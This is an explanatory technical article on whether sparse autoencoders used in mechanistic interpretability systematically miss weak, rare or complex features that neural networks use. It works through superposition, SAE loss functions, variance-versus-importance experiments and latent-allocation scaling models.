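# Do sparse autoencoders miss weak, rare or complex features that models use?

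## What does a sparse autoencoder learn, and what would count as missing a feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a very large set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by studying their internals, use SAEs mostly on language models. A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of numbers and revises that vector layer by layer until it can predict the next token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model used in much of this research, an activation has 2,304 entries, none of them labeled.

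Researchers hope to find features in those numbers. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", whether or not any tool has found it. The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting any function of the input as a feature, or only the properties that people can understand. They ended up defining a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. This definition can include features that nobody has a word for yet.

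The same paper described the model of activations that SAEs assume. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A feature can be a complicated, nonlinear function of the input, but the activation has to be a linear function of the feature values.

### Superposition

An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. They set each feature's importance (its weight in the training loss) separately from its sparsity (how often it is absent). When the features were always present,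 the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Features stored in overlapping directions interfere with one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two on-or-off features are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Here h is 1 when only the first feature is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither or both are. If each feature appears independently on 1% of inputs, the ambiguous case of both together occurs on one input in ten thousand. A readout that clips negative values to zero then recovers about 99% of each feature's variance, while a linear readout recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are. A nonlinear readout can therefore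 recover features in superposition in principle, provided that few are present at a time.

### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE is an attempt at such a readout when nobody knows the features in advance. It takes an activation x with n entries, computes a much longer vector z with m entries, and rebuilds the activation from z:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

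Each entry of z is a latent. The function σ sets most latents to zero on any given input, so only a few contribute to the rebuilt activation. Each latent has a column in the decoder matrix W_dec, which is the direction in activation space that the latent adds in proportion to its value. These columns form the dictionary, a name that *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) traces to the older literature on sparse dictionary learning. A latent is only a candidate feature, and researchers disagree about how well latents match the model's actual features.

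Training adjusts the matrices to lower a loss which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write in this general form, with an optional auxiliary term that the formula below leaves out:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, S, grows as the latents become less sparse, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Neither term refers to the language model's output. An SAE of this standard kind learns from a large sample of activations, often half a billion tokens or more, and from nothing else. (End-to-end training, a later variant, does bring the output in.)

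SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The original design uses an L1 penalty on the sum of the latents' values, which drives weak latents to zero but also makes strong ones smaller than they should be. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) adopted TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each input. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) proposed keeping the largest latents across a whole batch, so that one input can use more than k and another fewer. After training, BatchTopK switches to a single fixed threshold. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, zeroes any value below it, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

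These dictionaries can be very large. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. But not all latents are necessarily in use, because some die, meaning they stop activating and add nothing to any reconstruction. In smaller trials without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of latents die. They kept this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder better and adding a loss term that trains dead latents on the remaining reconstruction error.

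### Three scores

L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}$$

Many papers report one minus this number as "explained variance". The unreconstructed part of the activation, x − x̂, is called dark matter, as in Engels, Smith and Tegmark's *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Splice cost tests behaviour by measuring how much the language model's cross-entropy loss rises when SAE reconstructions replace its activations. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

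In a small example, four tokens have the activations (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and an SAE has two latents, which point along (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The SAE reconstructs the first two activations perfectly with one latent each, and returns (0, 0) for the others with no latent active. L0 is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. The average squared error is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 and the total variance is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, so the FVU is 0.5/5 = 0.1. If the model's loss was 2.0 on every token, and splicing in the SAE's output raises it to 3.0 on the last two, the average loss rises by 0.5. By the usual score, this SAE explains 90% of the variance, although it recovers nothing from two of the four activations.

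In real models, too, a lower FVU doesn't always mean less damage to the model's predictions when the SAE is spliced in. At every sparsity level that Bussmann and colleagues tried on Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had a lower FVU than JumpReLU, but it did less damage only at the sparsest setting, with 16 latents active on average. Researchers usually compare this damage with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros, which harms a model so much that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. By that measure, the 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance, but they calculated that GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

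### Variance, frequency and importance

Reconstruction error weights a feature by its variance. If a feature is present on a fraction p of inputs, always with strength a along a direction of length one, its variance is a²p(1 − p) and its frequency is p. Its importance is how much the model's output changes when the feature is removed or altered, which can't be calculated from a and p. The three features in this table are invented and have perpendicular directions. In the table, importance means the rise in the model's loss, on inputs where the feature is present, after the feature is removed.

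| Invented feature | Frequency | Strength | Variance | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token is blank space used for layout | 10% | 10 | 9.0 | 0.01 |
| The sentence is in the past tense | 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| The patient is allergic to the drug under discussion | 0.1% | 5 | 0.025 | 3.0 |

The layout feature has the highest variance, the past-tense feature is the most frequent, and the allergy feature is the most important. An SAE that rebuilt the layout feature exactly and replaced the other two with their averages would have an FVU of about 3%. The splice cost can also stay low when an SAE misses a rare feature, because it is an average over all inputs. Losing the allergy feature completely would add only 3.0 × 0.001 = 0.003 to it.

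The allergy feature is both rare (present on few inputs) and quiet (accounting for little of the total variance). A feature can also have only one of these properties. The past-tense feature is fairly quiet although it is present half the time, and a rare feature with a large enough strength would not be quiet. Complexity is separate from both. A complex feature is a highly nonlinear function of the input, such as parity (whether an even number of several yes-or-no facts are true). The SAE's loss has no term for complexity, so complexity could affect what an SAE learns only indirectly, for instance if networks give complex features weaker directions.

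Measuring importance takes an intervention. A probe, meaning a simple classifier trained on activations, can show that a feature is readable there, but the network may never read it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, insist on this difference between predicting from a feature and showing that the model uses it. They also explain how to edit a latent without mixing in the SAE's own errors. The experimenter changes the latents from z to z′ and adds only the difference to the original activation:

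$$x' = x + W_{dec}(z' - z)$$

Even a clean edit can be misleading. It may change the model's behavior through a pathway that is inactive in the unedited model. A feature that the model uses may also look unnecessary because a second pathway carries the same information.

### Four ways to miss a feature

An SAE most plainly misses a feature when none of its latents represents it. In synthetic data, where researchers know the true feature directions, they can check for this by measuring the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest one in the SAE's dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with 3,200 synthetic features in 100 dimensions. When the features varied widely in frequency, three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of them while explaining about 71% of the variance. The true features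 of a real language model are unknown, so Gao and colleagues instead used 61 binary classification tasks, on properties such as sentiment and language, and looked for the single latent that did best on each. They acknowledged that this method relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

A latent may also represent a feature on only some of the inputs where it is present, or mix it with another feature. In absorption, a general latent stays at zero on inputs where a more specific latent represents its direction instead. A latent at zero is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing from the activation, or even from the reconstruction. A latent whose direction closely matches a feature may also fail to detect it. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment in which 22 features had a close match in the dictionary, but for 2 of them the matching latent never activated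 when the feature was present. In a deliberately degraded dictionary, this happened for as many as 17 features. Mixing occurs in hedging, where an SAE with too few latents merges features that tend to occur together. But as Shi and colleagues also note, the network may itself merge two properties that people would list separately, and an SAE that merges them too describes the network correctly.

Sparse autoencoders spread some features over many latents. Shi and colleagues cite a case from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, where a two-valued fact about the position of a name in a sentence was spread across at least ten latents. Each of these activated on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. The reconstruction can still be accurate, but someone inspecting the latents one at a time would not find the feature. Something similar can happen with a feature manifold, a feature whose values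 form a curve or surface instead of a line. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

Finally, an SAE can have a latent for a feature and still reconstruct the feature badly, in a way that barely affects the score. Suppose the allergy feature has a strength of 5 in the activation but only 1 in the reconstruction. The squared error is 16 on one input in a thousand, or 0.016 on average, which adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the FVU in the example above. The model's later layers, however, would receive only a fifth of the signal. These failures need different tests, and the sections below cover the evidence on each.

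An SAE with fewer latents than the network has features will leave some features without a latent of their own. The suspicion is that these misses are systematic, meaning that someone who knew a feature's variance, frequency or complexity could have predicted the miss before training. If misses were random, several SAEs trained from different starting points might fill one another's gaps, but systematic misses would recur in all of them. Systematic misses would also undermine "enumerative safety", which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls an ambitious dream of the field. The idea is that a complete list of a model's features would guarantee that the model will not engage in dangerous behaviour such as deception.

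A missed feature matters only if the model uses it. If the model computes a property but doesn't use it, an SAE that misses that property has lost nothing relevant to the model's behaviour. But Gao and colleagues acknowledged that an SAE with any reconstruction error may fail to capture the features most relevant to behaviour. The question is therefore whether variance, frequency or complexity predicts which features an SAE misses, and whether the model uses those features.

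## Do neural networks use features that take up little variance?

Small networks trained on artificial tasks do use features that take up little variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output several features of each input, with each feature determining exactly one output. The features were statistically independent, so the network couldn't infer one from another. This let the researchers check whether features with the same role in the task also took up equal shares of the activations' variance.

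### One bit against the parity of four

Their simplest network was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of fully connected layers. It had four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. The input was a string of ones and zeros, 32 of them according to the paper's main text and 64 according to its appendix. The easy feature was the value of one input bit, A. The hard feature was the parity of four other bits, and the remaining bits were noise:

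$$f_{easy} = A, \qquad f_{hard} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

Parity is hard because partial information is useless. Someone who knows three of the four bits can still only guess. (In the main runs the network received four copies of A, to match the four bits behind the hard feature. A single copy gave much the same result.)

The researchers measured variance in the last hidden layer, whose 64 numbers feed directly into the outputs. By that point the network has computed both features and only has to read them off. For each feature they fitted a linear regression that predicted the activation φ from the feature's value f alone, then calculated how much of the variance this prediction accounted for on held-out inputs:

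$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_f f - \phi \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi \rVert^2}$$

Here φ has its mean subtracted, and W_f contains the regression coefficients. For a yes-or-no feature, the numerator falls by a²p(1 − p). This is the same variance as in the earlier table, except that a is now the distance between the average activation with the feature and the average without it.

The network got both features right on every held-out input, but *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), an essay that presents these experiments to neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for around 5%. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew most while accuracy on the hard feature was improving.

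The gap is large enough that common tools can miss the hard feature. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions with the most variance. In this network, the top two components separated the inputs by the easy feature alone. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two, accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature recovered only when they kept at least four components. In networks trained on two, three or four easy features, each additional easy feature moved the hard feature one component lower in the ranking by variance.

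A regression shows only that a feature can be read from the activations, so the researchers also tested whether changing the activations changed the network's answers. They took the difference between the activations predicted with a feature present and with it absent, and added multiples of that difference to the activation for each test input. This flipped the network's answer about that feature on every input. The answer about the other feature stayed the same unless they added an extremely large multiple of the hard feature's difference. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change in the activations than flipping the answer about the easy one. A weak signal is therefore enough for the output layer, which must respond more steeply to it than to a strong one.

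### Why the hard feature is quiet

The network learned the easy feature first, but this seems to explain only part of the gap in variance between the two features. Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had mastered it, then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still overtook the hard one soon after the networks began training on it.

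The other cause is that a network can compute the same nonlinear feature in several ways, which produce different activations. The smallest example is the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, X and Y, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One network might compute "X or Y" and "X and Y" and subtract the second from the first. Another might compute "X but not Y" and "Y but not X" and add them.

| X, Y | XOR | (X or Y, X and Y) | (X but not Y, Y but not X) |
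|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Both codes give the right answer, but they discard different information. The "or/and" code represents 0, 1 and 1, 0 identically, while the "but not" code represents 0, 0 and 1, 1 identically, so neither code can be computed from the other. If the four inputs are equally common, the total variance in either code is 0.375, and the value of XOR accounts for 0.125 of it, or one third. The other two thirds come from other distinctions the network made while computing XOR. By contrast, when a network copies a single bit into one unit, the bit's value explains all of the variance.

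Lampinen and colleagues therefore ran the regression again with a separate coefficient for every pattern of the hard feature's input bits (16 patterns for four-bit parity). This regression captures any function of those bits, including the intermediate steps. The gap remained in networks that had learned both features together. It vanished in networks that had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature's inputs came out slightly ahead. Learning order and the variety of possible codes account for the gap only in combination.

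The 5% figure therefore understates how much of the network's variance comes from computing parity, because it leaves out intermediate quantities that don't line up with parity itself. Someone looking for a "parity direction" would find only a weak one. Complex features also depended on fewer units than simple ones did, even in networks that had learned the complex features first.

### Rarity, position and exceptions

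Rarer features also took up less variance, even though the networks again got everything right. These networks were trained on two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in half the inputs and the other in a tenth. Part of the difference follows from frequency alone. At constant strength, a feature's variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of inputs that contain it, so going from half the inputs to a tenth reduces the variance by 64%. The researchers' own explanation is that a common feature receives more training updates and so is learned earlier.

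They found similar patterns in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. These transformers were given strings of letters and output eight features of each string, one after another. Just before the output, simple features (an exact match to a given sequence) took up more variance than complex ones (the parity of the number of matches), and features output early took up more than features output late. With artificial English sentences, the variance a feature took up depended on how many possible values it had. The identity of a noun took up far more variance than whether it was singular or plural.

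There were exceptions. In transformers trained on nested brackets, the maximum nesting depth, a fairly complex property, took up the most variance in the encoder (the half that reads the input). Color took up more variance than shape in ordinary image networks, but shape took up more in residual networks, whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it, even though these networks had learned color first. That result reversed when the researchers added irrelevant objects to the images. In MLPs trained with the Adam optimizer and dropout, which switches off random units during training, the hard feature ended up with slightly more variance. The experiments therefore support a tendency for complex features to take up less variance, with many interactions that nobody can yet predict. They give firmer support to the more general claim that a feature's share of the variance is a poor guide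 to how much the network uses it.

### Looking where the signal is strong

Lampinen and colleagues argue in a 2025 essay that this is a problem for anyone who wants to understand a network or a brain completely. Many standard methods treat variance as a proxy for importance, explicitly in PCA and implicitly in regression onto neural activity and comparisons of similarity between systems. These methods find real features that affect behavior, but researchers who rely on them risk a "streetlight effect", in which they study the features with strong signals and overlook others that matter as much. The 2024 paper had already raised this concern about SAEs, because they minimize squared reconstruction error, but it didn't test one.

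Interventions don't solve the problem by themselves, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same variance-driven tools. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the effect of another that normally contributes to the same behavior, making the first look like the only cause.

The essay's most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a form of cryptography that lets a computer carry out any algebraic calculation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each step produces a scrambled result that, once decrypted, equals the result of the same step in the ordinary calculation. The computation is perfectly systematic, yet an observer without the key would find no readable trace of the quantities in use. This proves that a system can use a feature without representing it in any simple form. It isn't evidence that trained networks do so, and according to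 the essay, such encryption is too slow for many practical uses. The need for efficiency may push both brains and networks toward more readable codes.

One could object that "bias" is the wrong word, because the network really does compute the features differently, and the differences have consequences, such as the size of the push needed to change an answer. In another of the 2024 experiments, which strengthens this objection, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's activations to predict a label for which the easy and hard features were equally good evidence. When both were strong evidence, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. Variance thus affected what the classifiers learned, so a method sensitive to variance is detecting a real difference between the features. The essay is sympathetic to the objection but argues that, whatever the differences are called,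 they still lead researchers to wrong conclusions about which features a system uses. That is enough to answer the objection where SAEs are concerned, because an accurate description of the MLP would include parity as a weak signal, and a description that left parity out would be wrong about half of what the network does.

Ignoring variance would be no better, according to the essay, because much of the low-variance activity is noise. The MLP's last hidden layer has 64 dimensions but feeds only two outputs, so at least 62 of those dimensions can't affect the answers, and a random low-variance direction is far more likely to be useless than to encode parity.

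### An image classifier

The toy MLP's designers gave its features equal roles, but features in a network trained on realistic data may not have equal roles. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) studied ResNet50, a residual network trained to classify photographs. The researchers extracted 10,000 directions from its penultimate layer and scored each one's complexity by how early in the network a linear probe could read it. Detectors for sky and watermarks were among the simplest, and detectors for whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. More complex features tended to appear later in training, with a correlation near 0.5.

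The researchers measured a feature's importance as its average contribution to the score of the predicted class. Complex features were less important by this measure, which suggests that a network free to choose its own features relies more on simple ones. But when the researchers removed the most complex features step by step, the classifier's performance dropped noticeably. They called these "support features", which contribute little individually but a good deal together.

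The method could make complex features look less important than they are. A contribution is a feature's value multiplied by a weight, so weak features tend to score low on importance. A feature with little variance also gets a higher complexity score, because it counts as harder to read. Fel and colleagues assumed that the features' variances were around one, but to the extent that they differ, a weak feature would look both complex and unimportant. The 10,000 directions also came from a dictionary trained to reconstruct activations, much as an SAE is, so they could not include a feature that was missing from the reconstructions. Little can have been lost on typical images, since the reconstructions led to the same prediction as the original activations more than 99% of the time.

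### Language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features and their roles, so researchers instead test whether the directions with the most variance are the ones that affect the output. In the single-author preprint *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) tested six models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, two directions held 90% of the variance. Removing all variation along those two directions did not visibly harm the model's predictions on a sample passage.

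Quemy then pushed the activations in different directions by 5% of their typical length and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Pushes along the eight directions with the most variance changed them by 0.12 nats on average (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy loss with natural logarithms). Pushes along random directions changed them by 0.56 nats, and pushes along the eight directions to which the output is most sensitive changed them by 6.0. So in this layer, the output is less sensitive to the highest-variance directions than to random ones. But these pushes were artificial, and activations might rarely move along the sensitive directions when the model runs normally.

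Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance, which hold about 99% of the total, raised GPT-2's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) from 29 to 269. Keeping 32 directions chosen for their effect on the output still raised it to 236. Most of the increase therefore came from keeping so few directions, and the result doesn't prove that the lost 1% of variance was vital. All six models needed 70–90% of their dimensions to stay within 5% of their normal perplexity.

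GPT-2 is also the most extreme case. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested, the variance was spread more widely, and choosing directions by variance worked slightly better than choosing them by their effect on the output. In a middle layer, the variance was concentrated in one direction in Qwen but not in Pythia-70M. However, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found one direction with up to 93% of the variance in the middle layers of the larger Pythia-160M. How misleading variance is evidently depends on the model and the layer.

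*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026), a company preprint with only 16 held-out text samples, proposes that a direction's importance equals its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. When Salfati kept only the 256 highest-variance directions in GPT-2's middle layers, which hold about 99.9% of the variance, perplexity still tripled from 47 to 145. Salfati also reports that sensitivity in GPT-2 is roughly the same in all directions. If so, the formula implies that importance does follow variance, contrary to the title. The title's claim therefore depends on the perplexity result, which shows that the model needs its lowest-variance directions but not that it can do without the highest-variance ones.

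In a task where a language model has to work out which of two named people receives something, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) identified 15 SAE latents that responded selectively to the names. These explained 31% of the activation's variance, while the ten strongest latents explained 84% and the whole SAE explained 99.7%. Most of the variance therefore concerned something other than the names, although a latent that responds to a name need not influence the answer. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) measured influence on the output for 50 concepts in four families of language models. A direction changed the output only if the output was sensitive to it, the context left room for the concept, and the direction matched the way the model represented the concept in that context. The effective directions lay in a small subspace that varied with the context.

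If different contexts need different dimensions, this result is consistent with Quemy's finding that models need most of their dimensions. A direction that is essential in a few contexts and unused in the rest would have little variance overall. Quemy's breakdown by token also suggests this. The typical prediction of a token in the most frequent quarter survived compression of the activations to 8 dimensions, while the typical prediction of one in the rarest quarter needed more than 128.

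## Why would the training loss pass over weak, rare or complex features?

An SAE has a limited number of latents, and training moves them to wherever they lower the loss most. The SAE's design doesn't exclude features with little variance, but whether a feature gets a latent depends on how much that latent would lower the loss. This reduction is easy to calculate in a simple case.

### The value of one latent

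Suppose a feature is present on a fraction p of inputs, always with strength a, and its direction is perpendicular to every other feature's. An SAE with an L1 penalty of λ has one latent for this feature, with a decoder direction of length one (biases are ignored here). When the feature is present, the latent takes some value z, which leaves a squared error of (a − z)² and adds a penalty of λz. When the feature is absent, the latent stays at zero and costs nothing. The expected loss is

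$$\ell(z) = p\left[(a - z)^2 + \lambda z\right]$$

This is lowest at z = a − λ/2, so the best value is always λ/2 below the true strength. At that value the loss is p(λa − λ²/4). Without the latent it would be pa², so the latent lowers the loss by

$$pa^2 - p\left(\lambda a - \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = p\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

This formula holds if a is greater than λ/2. For a weaker feature the best value is zero, and the latent is worth nothing.

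Suppose λ = 0.4 and two features, one of strength 3 and one of strength 0.3, each appear on 1% of inputs. A latent for the stronger feature lowers the loss by 0.01 × 2.8² = 0.0784, while a latent for the weaker one lowers it by 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. The weaker feature has 100 times less variance, but its latent reduces the loss 784 times less, so the penalty magnifies the disadvantage. Even if the weaker feature gets a latent, the SAE reconstructs it at only a third of its true strength, compared with 93% for the stronger one.

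A feature's frequency multiplies the reduction in loss from giving it a latent, but doesn't change the cutoff. A latent for a feature above the cutoff lowers the loss at least a little, however rare the feature is. Rarity therefore matters mainly because the number of latents is limited, so a latent for a rare feature has to lower the loss more per appearance than one for a common feature to be worth including.

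The formula doesn't include a feature's importance to the model. In the invented example of the medical text, a latent for the layout feature (strength 10, on 10% of inputs) would lower the loss roughly 400 times as much as one for the allergy feature (strength 5, on 0.1% of inputs). That ratio would be the same even if the model didn't use the allergy feature.

A feature's complexity can matter here only if it affects the feature's strength. In the network that Lampinen and colleagues trained, the parity feature had about a tenth of the easy feature's variance, so if the two were equally frequent, parity had about a third of the easy feature's strength. If the easy feature had a strength of 3, then at λ = 0.4 a latent for parity would lower the loss by less than a tenth as much as a latent for the easy feature. At λ = 1.9, the parity latent would not lower the loss at all, but the easy feature's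 latent still would.

The derivation assumes that decoder directions have a fixed length, that each feature has a constant strength, and that features don't overlap. If directions could have any length, training could avoid most of the penalty by making the latent's value small and its direction long. If a feature's strength varied, the cutoff would apply to each input separately, and the SAE would represent the feature only on inputs where it was strong. If features overlapped, the benefit of adding a latent would depend on which other latents the SAE already had.

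Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the constant shortfall and the cutoff, then tested for their effects in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. In every layer but the last, the SAE's reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the original activations. Wright and Sharkey then retrained only the decoder and a scaling factor for each latent, without the penalty. This reduced the squared error by 9%, and it reduced the increase in perplexity caused by using the reconstructions in place of the original activations by 24%. Correcting the latents' values therefore removed a larger share of the damage to the model's predictions than of the error that the SAE's loss measures.

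The formula predicts that frequency has no effect on the shortfall, but measurements showed that frequent latents needed larger corrections. Weak latents did too, as expected. Wright and Sharkey concluded that the penalty mostly suppresses features that are frequent but weak. However, they had left out a large group of latents that almost never activated, so the comparison can't show what happened to features that didn't get a working latent.

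They also proposed that rarity could do harm through interference between features in superposition, which sometimes makes a latent activate because of a neighboring feature. If the latent's own feature appears on one input in a thousand, and interference activates the latent on another one in a thousand, half of its activations are false. These false activations would lower the value that the latent learns, and retraining the decoder wouldn't fix this.

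### Competition for places

The L1 penalty biases latent values downward, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call "shrinkage". Their Gated SAE reduces it by separating the choice of which latents are active from the estimate of their values. TopK avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' test for shrinkage, which keeps each SAE's active latents fixed and recalculates only their values to minimize the reconstruction error. The L1 SAE's original values were too low. The TopK SAE's values changed only slightly, and in no consistent direction.

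But TopK still has a cutoff, and the other latents determine where it lies. Suppose the features are again perpendicular, and c is the smallest of the k values that the SAE would keep on a given input without the new latent. If a is greater than c, the new latent takes that place and lowers the squared error by a² − c². Otherwise it does nothing. Its expected value is therefore

$$p\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(a^2 - c^2,\, 0)\right]$$

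where the average is over inputs that contain the feature. A feature of strength 0.3 gets no place on an input where k others are stronger, even if the model depends on it there. On a simpler input with fewer active features, the SAE can reconstruct it at full strength. BatchTopK makes this less rigid. JumpReLU charges a fixed λ for each active latent, so a latent is worth p(a² − λ) if a is greater than √λ.

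A latent that never activates also gets no training signal from the reconstruction error, so that error can't revive it. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that these dead latents result from the geometry of sparse coding. When feature directions are similar, a small change in the activation can change which latents the best code uses, and the SAE's one-layer encoder has difficulty tracking those changes. They tested this on synthetic data in which every direction shared a large common component. More than 95% of TopK's latents died at typical sparsity levels, compared with about 41% in their own design. They used none of the usual countermeasures against dead latents, so the comparison overstates how badly TopK does in practice.

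The design of Chaudhry and colleagues may be unsuitable for rare features. It gives each latent its own penalty, which rises as the latent's average activation falls. That average includes the inputs where the latent is zero, so a strong but rare latent has a low average. The cutoff therefore depends on frequency, which it does not under the ordinary L1 penalty. In the simplest version of the rule, a latent that activates a hundred times less often than an equally strong one gets a hundred times the penalty. With λ = 0.4 for the common latent, the rare one's cutoff would rise from 0.2 to 20. A warm-up period delays the adjustment and a cap limits it, but the rule, which was meant to remove spurious latents, cannot distinguish a rare feature from noise.

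### Dividing latents among features

The value of a single latent doesn't settle how an SAE should divide many latents among many features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as an allocation problem, using a model that Ari Brill had devised for the scaling of neural networks. An SAE has N latents and gives nᵢ of them to feature i, which is present on a fraction pᵢ of inputs. Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the lowest average loss that nᵢ latents can achieve on that feature when it is present. The best allocation solves

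$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \ldots} \; \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

In the simplest case, each feature is either absent or present with strength one. A feature without a latent then adds 1 to the loss whenever it appears, and a feature with a latent adds about λ. A second latent for the same feature doesn't reduce the loss further, so the best SAE with N latents gives one to each of the N most frequent features. As N grows, the SAE learns more features in order of frequency. Michaud and colleagues note that Anthropic researchers saw roughly this pattern in SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

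Features are ordered by frequency alone only because they all have the same strength. If strengths differ, the order follows the earlier formula, p(a − λ/2)². With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 3 on 1% of inputs comes before a feature of strength 1 on 12% of them. A rare feature can therefore get a latent early if it is strong enough, but a feature that is both rare and weak gets one very late.

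With feature manifolds, however, extra latents can keep lowering the loss. Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle of radius one, and four latents point right, up, left and down. A value halfway between right and up needs two latents at about 0.7 each, a total of 1.4. A fifth latent pointing straight at that value would need an activation of only 1, which cuts the L1 penalty there by nearly 30%. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on such a circle, each latent was active on a shorter arc as they added more, and the loss could keep falling slightly through dozens of latents before it leveled off.

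This "tiling" of a common manifold can lower the loss more than representing a new feature does. Suppose the circle appears on one input in ten, and another latent for it would lower the average loss on those inputs by 0.001. That latent would lower the overall average loss by 0.0001. With λ = 0.4, a latent for a feature of strength 3 that appears on one input in 100,000 would lower it by only 0.00008. The loss is therefore lower if the autoencoder divides the circle more finely and leaves the new feature out.

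To see how this develops as SAEs grow, Michaud and colleagues assumed that both frequencies and losses follow power laws:

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L_i(n) = n^{-\beta}$$

Here i is the feature's rank by frequency. A large α means that frequencies fall off quickly, and a small β means that extra latents for a feature keep paying off for a long time. At the best allocation, one more latent is worth the same wherever it goes, which gives

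$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If β is smaller than α, these numbers fall off so steeply that the most common features keep a fixed share of all latents however large the SAE becomes. The number of features with at least one latent then grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N.

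Even a single manifold can cause the problem. In one simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature a manifold, with a loss that followed the power law, and made all the others discrete. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents divided up the one manifold. This would not have been visible in the overall loss, because it falls as a smooth power law in both regimes.

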